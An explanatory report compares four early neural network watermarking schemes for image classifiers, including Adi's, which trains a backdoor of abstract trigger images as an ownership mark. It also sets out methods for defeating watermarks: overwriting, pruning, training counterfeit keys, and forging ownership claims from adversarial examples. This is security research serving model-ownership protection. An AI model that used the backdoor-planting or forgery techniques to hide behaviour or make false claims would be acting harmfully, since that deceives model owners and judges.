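# Yossi Adi's backdoor watermark and three other neural network watermarks of 2017 and 2018

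## What a model watermark has to prove, and Uchida's mark in the weights

A neural network watermark is a hidden mark in a trained model that the model's owner can later use as evidence of ownership. Publishers of images, audio and video have long hidden such marks in their files, and in 2017 and 2018 several research groups developed ways to do the same for neural networks.

A trained network is expensive to make, but it is stored as a file that is easy to copy. Training takes data, computing time and expert work; Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, cite a cost of about $40 million for the language model GPT-4. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* that a company selling such files has to reckon with customers who resell them or pass them on outside the licence. The owner may then get hold of the copy itself, or may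 find only an online service whose answers look suspiciously like the original's. A thief can also steal a network without taking the file, by training a surrogate on the answers of its query service. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, count both exact copies and such surrogates as stolen.

How an owner can check a suspect model for a watermark depends on their access to the model. In white-box verification, the owner reads the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers. In black-box verification, the owner sends the model inputs and sees only its answers. Both require a key, a secret without which nobody can check for the mark. A zero-bit mark is only present or absent, while a multi-bit mark carries a message, such as a customer number.

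Both thieves and honest users usually change a model before they use it. In *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, Li, Wang and Barni (2021) name two common operations that a watermark has to withstand. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, often for a new task, which changes its weights. Pruning sets a share of the weights, usually the smallest, to zero so that the model takes less computation to run.

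The mark also has to convince someone other than the owner. In Liu and colleagues' terms, an accuser brings a claim against a suspect, and a judge decides it. The suspect may be a thief who has tried to erase the mark, but the accuser may also be dishonest and produce a key that seems to fit a model they never marked. A scheme that allows such false claims of ownership is of little use in a dispute, however hard the mark is to erase.

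Adi and colleagues used a backdoor as their watermark. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model so that it gives chosen wrong answers on chosen inputs and normal answers elsewhere. This report compares their scheme with three others from the same period. Erwan Le Merrer and colleagues placed a mark at the boundary between a classifier's categories, and Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM used specially made trigger images. Owners check for these three marks through the model's answers, whereas Yusuke Uchida and colleagues wrote their mark directly into the weights.

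### Writing bits into one layer

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, mark a single convolutional layer of an image classifier. The layer has L filters, each a small block of S × S × D weights that the network slides across its input. The owner averages the L filters entry by entry and writes the result as a vector w of M = S × S × D numbers. The average does not depend on the order of the filters. This matters because anyone can reorder them and adjust the next layer to match without changing the network's outputs.

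The key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of w. The owner fixes it before training and keeps it secret. To read bit j, one multiplies row j of X by w, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

A small example with three weights and two bits shows the arithmetic. Let w = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), and let the rows of X be (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 0.5, 1). The first sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the first bit is 1. The second sum is −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the second bit is 0.

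In an unmarked model the bits come out more or less at random. To make them spell a chosen message b, the owner trains the network on a loss with two parts:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss for the classification task, and λ sets the weight of the marking term (0.01 in the experiments). E_R is the cross-entropy between the message and a softened reading of it:

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ)

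The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy case, the first sum, 0.8, gives y = 0.69. This already gives the correct bit, but the loss still falls as y approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the sum away from zero. The resulting margin later protects the bit when the weights shift. The derivative of E_R with respect to w is the sum, over all bits, of (yⱼ − bⱼ) times row j, so each training step moves w mostly along the rows for which yⱼ is still far from bⱼ.

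The method works because large networks have far more weights than their task requires. Many settings of the weights classify about equally well, and the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also carries the message. To see what happens without that freedom, Uchida and colleagues edited the weights of a finished network directly, keeping them as close as possible to their old values. A weak edit left 32.4% of the bits wrong, while one strong enough to write every bit raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%.

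### What the experiments showed

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier. The message was 256 bits long and went into a layer whose averaged vector w has 576 entries. Uchida and colleagues compared three designs of X:

| Design of X | What each row contains | Test error | Marking loss E_R after training |
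|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | a single 1, the rest zeros | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | a 1 and a −1, the rest zeros | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | independent draws from a standard normal distribution | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

With the direct design each bit is the sign of one entry of w, and with the difference design it depends on which of two entries is larger. Both concentrate the mark in a few entries, which gives the layer's weights an unusual distribution, and someone who plotted them could suspect a mark. A random X spreads every bit over all 576 entries, and the distribution of the weights looks like that of an unmarked layer. Uchida's team used the random design from then on. Its test error was 0.07 percentage points lower than without a mark, a difference of seven images out of 10,000. That is too small to show that marking helps, and the sensible reading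 is that the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The owner can add the mark to an already trained network while fine-tuning it. This gave a test error of 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without the mark. A seller could therefore put a different message into each customer's copy and trace a leak to its source.

To test whether fine-tuning erases the mark, Uchida and his coauthors retrained marked networks without the marking term, once on the same images and once moving from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, to CIFAR-10. The marking loss rose a little in both cases, but no bits changed. To test pruning, they zeroed the smallest weights of the marked layer. The message remained intact with 65% of the weights removed. At 80%, only two of the 256 bits were wrong, few enough for an ordinary error-correcting code to repair. This is roughly what one would expect,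 since small weights contribute little to the sums that determine the bits.

The mark held up somewhat less well in later tests. Yao and colleagues moved marked networks from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, and could still read 97.26% of the bits in one architecture and 92.18% in another. When they retrained only the marked layer and the final classifier, the first figure fell to 70.31%, but an attacker who did this would also get a worse model, with about 50% accuracy on the new task instead of 72%.

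Uchida and colleagues advise using a message with fewer bits than w has entries, but longer messages can work. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that in the layer where w has 576 entries, messages of up to 1,024 bits had no errors, but 2,048 bits failed. Messages can be longer than w because each bit imposes only an inequality on w, and a set of inequalities can have a solution even when there are more inequalities than unknowns.

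Two kinds of attack did much more harm. The first is overwriting, in which someone who knows the method trains a second mark into the same layer. In a preliminary test by Uchida and colleagues, a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest of three layers, 8.6% in the next and 0.4% in the largest. They left the problem open. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version by the same four authors, reports a test with a second mark of 1,024 bits. In the smallest layer, 51.1% of the original bits were then wrong, which is no better than random guessing, while the larger layers kept their low test error. As a partial answer, Nagai and colleagues suggest also keeping the position of the marked layer secret, but they concede that an attacker could overwrite several layers, or all of them.

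The second is imitation. Nagai and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, on the predictions of a marked one. The new network did nearly as well, with a test error of 8.40% against 8.05%, but 54% of the message bits came out wrong, which is no better than chance. The mark could not carry over because it is stored in the marked network's weights, which the new network never had. Anyone who can build a surrogate through a query service can therefore get a network without this mark.

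### A key to fit any message

All of these tests assume an honest owner. The scheme does much worse if the accuser may cheat, as the toy case shows. If we keep the weights w = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and change the sign of every entry in X, its two rows become (−1, 1, −2) and (1, −0.5, −1). The sums become −0.8 and 0.4, so the same weights now give the bits 0, 1.

The trick works for a message of any length. A forger who has the weights draws a random matrix, reads the bits it produces and flips the sign of each row that gives the wrong bit, which is half the rows on average. Without any training or search, he can then use the matrix to extract his own name from a model he had no part in making.

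A judge might notice that real marking pushes the sums far from zero, while flipping rows of the matrix leaves their distance from zero to chance. But the forger can remove this difference with the owner's own marking loss. The loss depends on X and w only through their product, so one can hold either fixed and train the other. Uchida and colleagues use it to update w and not X, and warn that this may confuse readers. The forger instead holds w fixed and trains X.

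Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, carried out this attack on a network marked by Uchida's method. They froze the weights and trained a counterfeit key for a 256-bit message of their own. This required no training data and took about 50 seconds, or about 2.5% of the time needed to train the network. The check detected the counterfeit mark at 100%, the same rate as the real one, and still did so after the network was fine-tuned for other tasks. The entries of the counterfeit key were almost indistinguishable from those of the real key.

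The forger cannot produce the key before seeing the weights. If owners had to fix their keys before releasing the model, for instance by publishing a cryptographic commitment that locks in the key without revealing it, a key made later to fit the weights would come too late. Uchida's scheme allows such a step, but the 2017 paper does not require it.

This is the first of three objections that Adi and colleagues raise to the scheme and to DeepMarks, a close relative. They write that the constructions "do not explicitly address fraudulent claims of ownership by adversaries". The forgeries by Fan and colleagues confirm this objection.

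They also object that the scheme is not meant to defend against attackers who know exactly how the marking works. This is a fair criticism of the 2017 paper, whose main tests cover only fine-tuning and pruning, which ordinary users do without thinking about the mark. An informed attacker would try overwriting, and the paper's own figures show how much damage that can do.

Their last objection is that a key can be used only once. To prove ownership, the owner has to show X, and anyone who has seen X can train the model until the watermark bits change. This objection separates the two schemes less than it seems to, because the basic version of Adi's scheme also reveals the key during verification and needs an additional cryptographic protocol to avoid doing so. They concede in a footnote that the same remedy could be implemented in Uchida's scheme. Since owners could also register a matrix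 in advance, the lasting difference is that Uchida's owner needs access to the suspect model's weights, while Adi's needs only its outputs.

### NeuralMark: tying the message to the key

NeuralMark, a later scheme by Yao and colleagues, keeps Uchida's way of reading and training the bits but no longer lets the owner choose the message, a freedom that a forger could exploit. Instead, the owner draws a random key matrix K and computes the message from it with a hash function, a standard cryptographic procedure that turns any input into a string of bits that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. A forger who adjusts his key to fit the weights also changes the message that the key has to produce, and the hash has no gradient for him to follow.

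The same bits also decide where the mark goes. The owner repeats the message along the list of the layer's weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. He repeats this selection on the weights he kept, for a total of four rounds in the image experiments, then averages the remaining weights in groups to get the vector that carries the mark. Two parties with different keys end up with mostly different weights, so a second mark does little damage to the first.

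The hash alone would not have been enough. In the conference version of the paper, Yao and colleagues consider a variant in which the owner picks the weights by some other secret rule. A forger could then repeat the sign trick by taking the identity matrix as his key, hashing it, and choosing weights whose signs match the resulting bits. Making the message determine which weights are selected prevents this.

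A judge accepts a claim if the message is the hash of the key and at least 227 of the 256 bits match (the threshold is 88.29%). If the hash behaves like a random function, a forged key has less than one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing.

When Yao and colleagues tested counterfeit keys, those for Uchida's scheme matched at 100% and those for NeuralMark at about 49%, close to chance. But they trained a key to fit Uchida's scheme, while for NeuralMark they tried ten random forgeries because they considered training one infeasible. The 49% is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the claim that NeuralMark resists forgery rests on the argument about the hash.

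The overwriting results are better evidence because both schemes faced the same attack. The attacker retrained each marked network for a new task while writing in a second mark. Both original marks stayed intact when the attacker's marking term was as strong as the owner's. At a thousand times that strength, only 53.90% of Uchida's bits could still be read correctly, against 100% of NeuralMark's, and the accuracy of both networks remained near 93%. Raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, was more effective. At ten times the usual rate, 92.18% of NeuralMark's bits were still correct, which is above the threshold, compared with 62.10% of Uchida's. At a hundred times the usual rate, NeuralMark's mark was gone too, but the network's accuracy had fallen to about 75%.

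NeuralMark assumes a fully trusted verifier, so it avoids the problem of the spent key by trusting the verifier to keep the key secret. The verifier still has to read the weights, and a suspect who offers only an online service doesn't need to hand them over.

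## Le Merrer's mark at the decision boundary

Nobody can read Uchida's mark through an online service, so *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) presents a zero-bit mark designed for black-box verification. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan say their own technical report introduced this setting. The owner keeps a short secret list of inputs, sends them to the suspect service and counts how many answers match the marked model's. Since the check needs only inputs and labels, it could in principle work for any classifier, not just a neural network.

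Le Merrer and his coauthors chose inputs near the model's decision boundary as their key. This boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Two good classifiers may agree on nearly every real image and still have slightly different boundaries. Ordinary images would make a poor key because every accurate classifier gives the same answers to them. Images with deliberately wrong labels, which Adi's and Zhang's teams used, would be more distinctive, but Le Merrer's team expected that training a model on them would damage its accuracy.

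### Building the key

To find such inputs, the owner uses adversarial examples, inputs changed very slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Le Merrer and colleagues make them with the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is an image with correct label y, θ is the model's weights, and J is the loss that training minimizes. The method computes how J changes with each pixel, rather than with each weight as in training, and then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases J.

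Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images answers A when 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive and B otherwise, and the correct answer is A. The loss rises when x₁ falls and x₂ grows, so with ε = 0.1 the image (0.5, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 0.7). Its score drops from 0.3 to −0.2, and the answer changes to B. The image (0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.7, 0.5), and its score drops from 1.6 to 1.1, so the answer remains A. In a real image, hundreds of small shifts add up in the same way.

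Le Merrer's team call the first kind of result a true adversary and the second a false adversary. The key contains equal numbers of both, each with its correct label. One key for a convolutional network included a perturbed 2 that the network classified as a 9, and a perturbed 9 that it still classified correctly.

The owner then fine-tunes the model on the key until it labels every input in the key correctly. This moves the boundary outwards around the true adversaries. The false adversaries, which the model already classifies correctly, keep the boundary from moving too far elsewhere. Le Merrer and colleagues call the method "frontier stitching" because they compare the process to stitching the boundary around the key inputs.

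### How many mismatches to allow

A marked model matches its whole key, but a thief may have altered the copy, so the test has to tolerate some mismatches. To decide how many, Le Merrer and colleagues model an unmarked classifier as a coin. They assume that each key input lies so close to the boundary that only two classes are in play, and that an unmarked model picks the key's label with probability 1/2. The number of mismatches Z in a key of n inputs then follows a binomial distribution:

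P(Z = z) = C(n, z) / 2ⁿ

Le Merrer and his coauthors want an unmarked model to pass less than 5% of the time, and for a key of n = 100 inputs they give a threshold of 42. The algorithm accepts a model only if it has *fewer* than 42 mismatches. An unmarked model has 41 or fewer with probability about 0.044, but 42 or fewer with probability about 0.067, so accepting 42 would miss the target. For a key of 20 inputs the threshold is 6, so the model may get at most five wrong, which happens by chance about 2% of the time.

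A suspect therefore needs at least 59 matches out of 100. This is a lenient standard for an accusation of theft, since about one in 23 models that answered by coin toss would meet it. An unaltered copy matches on all 100 queries, which would happen by coin toss once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so an owner who expects little tampering can require far more than 59. At the Amazon prices that Le Merrer and colleagues cite for January 2018, 100 queries cost one cent.

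### Experiments on handwritten digits

All of the experiments used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The three networks tested were a fully connected one with 98.4% accuracy, a convolutional one with 99.3% and a recurrent one with 99.2%. The recurrent network lost almost no accuracy when marked. The fully connected network lost 0.4% on average with a key of 20 inputs and 0.8% with a key of 100. A longer key therefore makes the model slightly worse, though it makes the test more reliable. These averages exclude keys that needed 100 or more training passes to embed (1,000 or more for the recurrent network).

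To look for false positives, Le Merrer and colleagues sent keys of 100 inputs to unmarked networks of all three types. Some of these networks passed the test when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, but none did at 0.5. The researchers therefore advise owners to choose a large ε, although their own default was 0.25. On a pixel scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.5 is no longer slight, since it can turn black and white pixels the same grey.

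The team then attacked marked models in three ways: by pruning, by compressing the weight matrices with singular value decomposition (a way of approximating a large matrix by smaller ones), and by overwriting. They disregarded any attack that left the model with less than 95% accuracy, on the grounds that a thief would have little use for the result. The main results for keys of 100 inputs were:

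| Network | Attack | Average mismatches | Marks still detected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 75% of weights pruned | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Convolutional | Overwriting | 17.8 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fully connected | 25% of weights pruned | 0.4 | 100% | 95.1% |
| Fully connected | 75% compression | 48.4 | 7.7% | 95.3% |
| Fully connected | Overwriting | 27.7 | 100% | 97.2% |
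| Recurrent | 25% of weights pruned | 14.0 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Recurrent | 50% of weights pruned | 59.9 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Recurrent | Overwriting | 37.4 | 88.4% | 98.9% |

The mark was robust in the convolutional network. Pruning 85% of the weights made detection unreliable, at 78.9%, but also reduced accuracy to 93.6%. In the recurrent network, pruning half of the weights erased every mark and lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Le Merrer and colleagues argue that thieves will hesitate to attack because, without the key, they cannot tell whether they have succeeded. That argument is weak when the attack reduces accuracy so little, since a thief could prune the model as a precaution.

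For the overwriting attack, Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned each marked model on 1,000 new adversarial examples, 20 times the number of true adversaries in the key. The marks mostly survived, but the recurrent network came close to the threshold on average and lost some of its marks.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* that Le Merrer's paper did not test ordinary fine-tuning on new images. When they tried it, the mark was often badly damaged. In a test on CIFAR-10, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that only 43.1% of the key still matched after prolonged fine-tuning, well short of the 59% that Le Merrer's test requires for a key of 100. The boundary is easy to shift slightly, which makes a model easy to mark but also means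 that further training can shift the boundary back.

### Passing the test by being good

The labels in the key are the correct ones, so an unmarked model can match them just by recognising the perturbed digits.

An independent model can look stolen more easily than the coin model suggests. Before marking, the owner's own model gets all 50 false adversaries right and all 50 true adversaries wrong, so it scores 50. If an independent model also gets the false adversaries right, as a good classifier might when the changes are small, it needs to get only nine of the 50 true adversaries right to reach 59 and look stolen. This probably explains the false positives at small ε. The true adversaries barely cross the owner's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie just beyond them, in which case that network classifies them correctly. A larger ε helps because it makes the inputs hard for other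 networks too, but then the test no longer relies on the inputs being so close to the boundary that the answer is a toss-up, which was the reason given for why it works.

In adversarial training, a standard way to make models resist adversarial examples, developers add such examples with correct labels to the training data. Le Merrer and colleagues note that their marking step resembles this procedure, and take it as a sign that marking need not harm the model. The resemblance also means that an honest competitor who trains a model to be robust may be teaching it to pass the watermark test.

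Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) make this objection explicitly in *SoK*, a comparison of eleven watermarking schemes. They point out that adversarial training can raise an unmarked model's score without any access to the owner's model. For each scheme, they also generated 100 keys of 100 inputs, tried them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and calculated the score that only 5% of unmarked models should exceed. For frontier stitching this was 53.3% on CIFAR-10, so Le Merrer's cutoff of 59 would have been safe. On ImageNet it was 71.6%, so the same cutoff would have misidentified unmarked models as copies more often than the promised 5% of the time.

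The ImageNet figure is the highest from several settings, with ε between 0.1 and 0.25, and a larger ε might have lowered it. The models were standard public ones without adversarial training, so the experiment does not measure how much that training would add. It shows that the coin model can fail even for ordinary classifiers, and that an owner has to set the threshold by testing unmarked models for the same task instead of calculating it in advance.

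Adi and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2018. They called the approach promising but wrote that it depends heavily on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others. Frontier stitching needs this because it identifies a model as unmarked only if the model gets enough of the key wrong. Adi's team pointed out that nobody knew exactly when adversarial examples transfer, or whether developers could make them transfer less.

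In the 2019 version of their paper, Le Merrer and colleagues address a broader form of this worry, that better defences might one day make adversarial examples impossible. They reply that a classifier exists to separate classes and so must have boundaries, and "there will always be means to cross those frontiers". The survey by Li and colleagues also assumes that adversarial images can always be made. Le Merrer's argument is a good reason to think that an owner can always find inputs that fool their own model, and so can build a key, but it does not answer Adi's objection. The test works only if those inputs also fool other people's models, and the existence of a boundary does not guarantee that.

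Later work supports Adi's side of the argument. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) distinguish examples that fool models in general from "conferrable" ones, which fool only the owner's model and models derived from it. To find conferrable examples, they trained 18 surrogates and 18 independent models, and kept inputs on which the surrogates repeated the original's mistake but the independent models did not. The method separated stolen from independent CIFAR-10 models perfectly in their main test, but it failed against a thief who trained a surrogate from scratch with adversarial training, which they describe as a way to limit transferability.

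Their method also reverses the test, treating a repeated mistake rather than a correct answer as evidence of copying. Two of frontier stitching's three inventors later took the same approach. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) leave the owner's model unchanged and collect ordinary images that it gets wrong. If a suspect model gives the same wrong answer, they count this as a sign of copying. The check always catches an exact copy. A suspect that answers correctly counts as innocent, so a better model is no longer accused because of its accuracy. On existing benchmarks, this simple check did about as well as far more elaborate methods.

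Correct labels also make the scheme easy to abuse. A dishonest accuser with access to someone else's model can perturb some images slightly, keep those that the model still labels correctly, and present them as a key that the model matches completely. A judge could expose a crude forgery by trying the key on other models, but Le Merrer's procedure does not include this step. The procedure can help an honest owner confirm a suspicion, but a court would need more evidence.

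### Only for exact copies

The owner can check for the mark through a query service, but the scheme does not claim to protect against theft through one. Le Merrer and colleagues say that their technique and the related black-box schemes, including Adi's and Zhang's, assume that the thief obtained a bit-for-bit copy of the marked model. They knew that attackers could instead approximate a model by querying it, but left marks that survive such imitation to future work. Lukas and colleagues likewise noted in their 2019 paper that frontier stitching had been tested only against modified copies, not against surrogates trained from scratch.

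The mark probably would not carry over reliably to a surrogate, which learns from the marked model's answers to the thief's queries. Those queries will mostly be ordinary images, but the mark changes the model's answers mainly in small regions around a few dozen perturbed inputs. A thief who never queries those regions gets little information about them.

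## Adi's backdoor mark and its cryptographic proof of ownership

A good unmarked classifier can pass Le Merrer's test because the labels in the key are correct. Adi and colleagues avoided this by training their model to give arbitrary answers that other models would be unlikely to give.

The spare capacity that holds Uchida's message also lets a network memorise a hundred unrelated answers. Security researchers had regarded this capacity as a weakness because whoever trains a model can use it to hide a backdoor. Adi's team used this capacity to carry a mark. Carsten Baum, one of Adi's co-authors, explains in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property* (2018) that they planted the memorised errors outside the range of inputs a customer would normally send. A customer therefore notices no loss of accuracy and could find the mark only by testing a very large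 number of inputs.

### The trigger set

The key is a trigger set, which consists of a backdoor's chosen inputs and their chosen labels. Adi's team collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". An abstract image has no correct class, and random labels follow no pattern that another model could learn from its own training, so an unmarked model should match them only by chance.

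The owner embeds the mark by mixing the trigger images into the ordinary training data. Adi's team added two of them to every batch of 100 training images, so each trigger appeared about ten times per pass through CIFAR-10. Adding four or eight per batch worked less well. The owner can add the triggers from the start of training or later, by training a finished model further.

### Fixing the key in advance

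A trigger set proves little by itself, because anyone can send a model 100 odd images, write down its answers and present the list as a key. Adi's scheme therefore uses commitments. The owner combines a secret x with a random string r, computes c = Com(x, r) and publishes c. Later the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they produce c. A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about x from c, and binding if the owner cannot find a different x and r that also produce c. Without r, an outsider could work out a committed CIFAR-10 label by trying all ten.

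The scheme has three algorithms: KeyGen, Mark and Verify. KeyGen draws the trigger images and their labels, and commits to each image and each label separately. For 100 images this makes 200 commitments, which the owner publishes while keeping the images, labels and random strings secret. Mark trains the backdoor into the model. Verify takes the opened key and a suspect model, and accepts the claim if every label is wrong for its image, every commitment opens correctly, and the model gives the chosen label for all but at most a fraction ε of the images. With ε = 0.1, a suspect model must match at least 90 labels out of 100.

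A label counts as wrong if it differs from what a human would answer, so only a person can check that the labels are wrong. Any label counts as wrong for an abstract image with no right answer.

Adi and colleagues require the commitments to be public, for example on a blockchain, before anyone runs Verify, so that nobody can invent a key after seeing a model. Publishing them before releasing the model is safer, because otherwise a forger with a copy could invent a key, publish commitments to it and then start a dispute. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts Adi's scheme to classifiers that represent data as very long vectors, and has the owner commit before deployment for this reason.

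### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Adi and colleagues define four security properties and prove that their scheme has them under certain assumptions:

| Property | Meaning | Main basis of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality-preserving | The marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one | The definition of a backdoor |
| Non-trivial ownership | Nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits models they have never seen | Binding commitments and the accuracy of the models |
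| Unremovability | Nobody can remove the mark cheaply and keep the accuracy, even if they know how the marking works | The assumption that strong backdoors exist |
| Unforgeability | Nobody who has only the owner's published commitments can use them to claim the model | The security of the commitments |

Theorem 1 of their paper states that the scheme is secure if commitments and "strong" backdoors exist. A backdoor is strong if two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap, and if removing the backdoor without knowing the trigger set takes about as much effort as training a new model. A thief can always train a new model and gain nothing from the theft, so the definition cannot require removal to be harder than that.

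The theorem therefore assumes that the backdoor is hard to remove. The proof adds that publishing the commitments does not help a thief remove it. If a thief had a removal method that used the commitments, they could be replaced, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because commitments hide their contents, no replacement could noticeably change how well the method works. The method would then succeed without any information about the real triggers, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is strong.

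The argument for non-trivial ownership is weaker. It relies on an accurate model misclassifying only a small share of ordinary images, so that a forger who commits to wrong labels in advance will match few of the model's outputs. But accuracy is an average over typical images, and a forger can choose unusual ones.

Liu and colleagues did this in the role of a dishonest accuser. They trained models on data similar to the suspect's, made 100 adversarial examples that fooled these models, and committed to the examples with the wrong labels. They needed no access to the suspect model, so a timestamp could not expose the fraud. Independent CIFAR-10 models gave the committed labels for 94.3% to 99.0% of the images, depending on how much their architecture and training data resembled the accuser's. For models trained on ten ImageNet classes, the range was 72.6% to 93.7%.

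If a judge required 90% matches, all three CIFAR-10 claims and one of the three ImageNet claims would succeed. A judge who also wants to recognise altered copies has to accept lower scores. The strictest thresholds Liu's team derived for Adi's scheme were 48% and 32%, and all six claims passed them easily. Verify would not detect the fraud either, since it checks that the labels are wrong but not that the images are abstract or the labels random.

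As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any key that fits all of them. It would be safer for the judge to choose the trigger set instead, but then every owner would have to involve a judge before marking a model, even if no dispute ever arose.

### How many trigger images are enough

The trigger set has to be large enough that nobody matches it by luck. Adi and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gives each of its |L| possible labels equally often when it sees an abstract image. A forger's label then matches with probability 1/|L|, and the forger needs a share of at least 1 − ε to match. To keep the chance of this below 2⁻ⁿ, they give the following condition for the size of the trigger set T:

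|T| > n · ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1)

This cannot be right. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the denominator is −0.8, so even an empty trigger set would satisfy the condition. The error is in both the preprint and the published version. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite for this step, says that the share of matches exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²|T|). Here t = 1 − ε − 1/|L|, which gives:

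|T| ≥ n · ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

For ten classes, ε = 0.1 and a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸, the right side is 88.7/1.28 = 69.3, so 70 images are enough. Adi's team used 100. A classifier with two classes would need 278, because lucky matches are much more common.

The corrected formula still assumes that models label meaningless images evenly, which they may not. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent ten million random inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10. One class received 99.6% of them, and five of the ten classes received none. If other models behave similarly, a forger could commit to 100 images of noise, all with the same label, and would only have to guess the favoured class. The chance of success might then be nearer one in ten than one in 2¹²⁸. Adi's images are abstract pictures rather than noise, so the skew for them may be smaller. The calculation holds if the labels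 are truly random, since a random label matches any answer with probability 1/|L|. A judge would therefore need evidence that the claimant did not pick the labels.

### Accuracy and fine-tuning

The experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. Marking had almost no effect on accuracy:

| Data | Model | Test accuracy | Trigger labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
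| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

Adi and colleagues then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning in four ways. They trained either the output layer alone or the whole network, and either kept the old output layer or first replaced it with random weights. The attacker had as many training images and passes through the data as the original owner. Models marked from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four tests. Models marked after training did worse, and the CIFAR-100 model lost much of its mark when the attacker replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network.

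The mark survives a new output layer, which is surprising because that layer turns the network's internal features into labels and the attacker trains it without any triggers. The earlier layers have probably learned to represent the abstract image labelled "automobile" much as they represent real cars, so a new output layer that learns to recognise cars also gives the trigger its old label. Adi's team similarly suggest that the model may store the triggers close to its ordinary training data.

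These results support the assumption of strong backdoors for one kind of attack, but do not prove it. The attack was also fairly gentle, because the fine-tuning used the small learning rate from the end of the original training. Yao's later tests of weight-based marks showed that a higher rate can do much more damage.

For the rival-mark test, Adi's team trained a second set of 100 trigger images into models marked from the start, using as many passes as for the first set. Both marks were then present. After further fine-tuning of the whole network, the original mark became slightly stronger, while the newer one weakened considerably. Baum sees this as a bonus, since it could expose a customer who adds a mark to claim the model. It wouldn't help an owner who also added the mark late, because both marks should then be similarly fragile, and the two sides would have to settle the dispute by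 the dates of their commitments.

### Where black-box verification stops

In the basic scheme, a judge needs only the suspect model's answers to the trigger images, so the check can be done through an online service. Some of the paper's other results require more access.

Comparing the durability of two marks is one example, because the judge has to fine-tune the suspect model and so needs its weights. Transfer to a new task is another. A thief who retrains a stolen model for different classes gives it a new output layer, and the model can then no longer return the labels in the key. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably break in this case. In their transfer tests, they therefore put the original output layer back before checking for the mark:

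| Transfer | Accuracy on the new task | Trigger labels matched with the old output layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 to STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

STL-10 is another small collection of labelled photographs. All three models would fail Verify with ε = 0.1, but the matches are still very strong statistical evidence. If the labels were random, an unrelated ImageNet model would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each label, and would match 24 out of 100 less than once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. The mark clearly survives in the earlier layers, but an owner who can only query the retrained model cannot access it.

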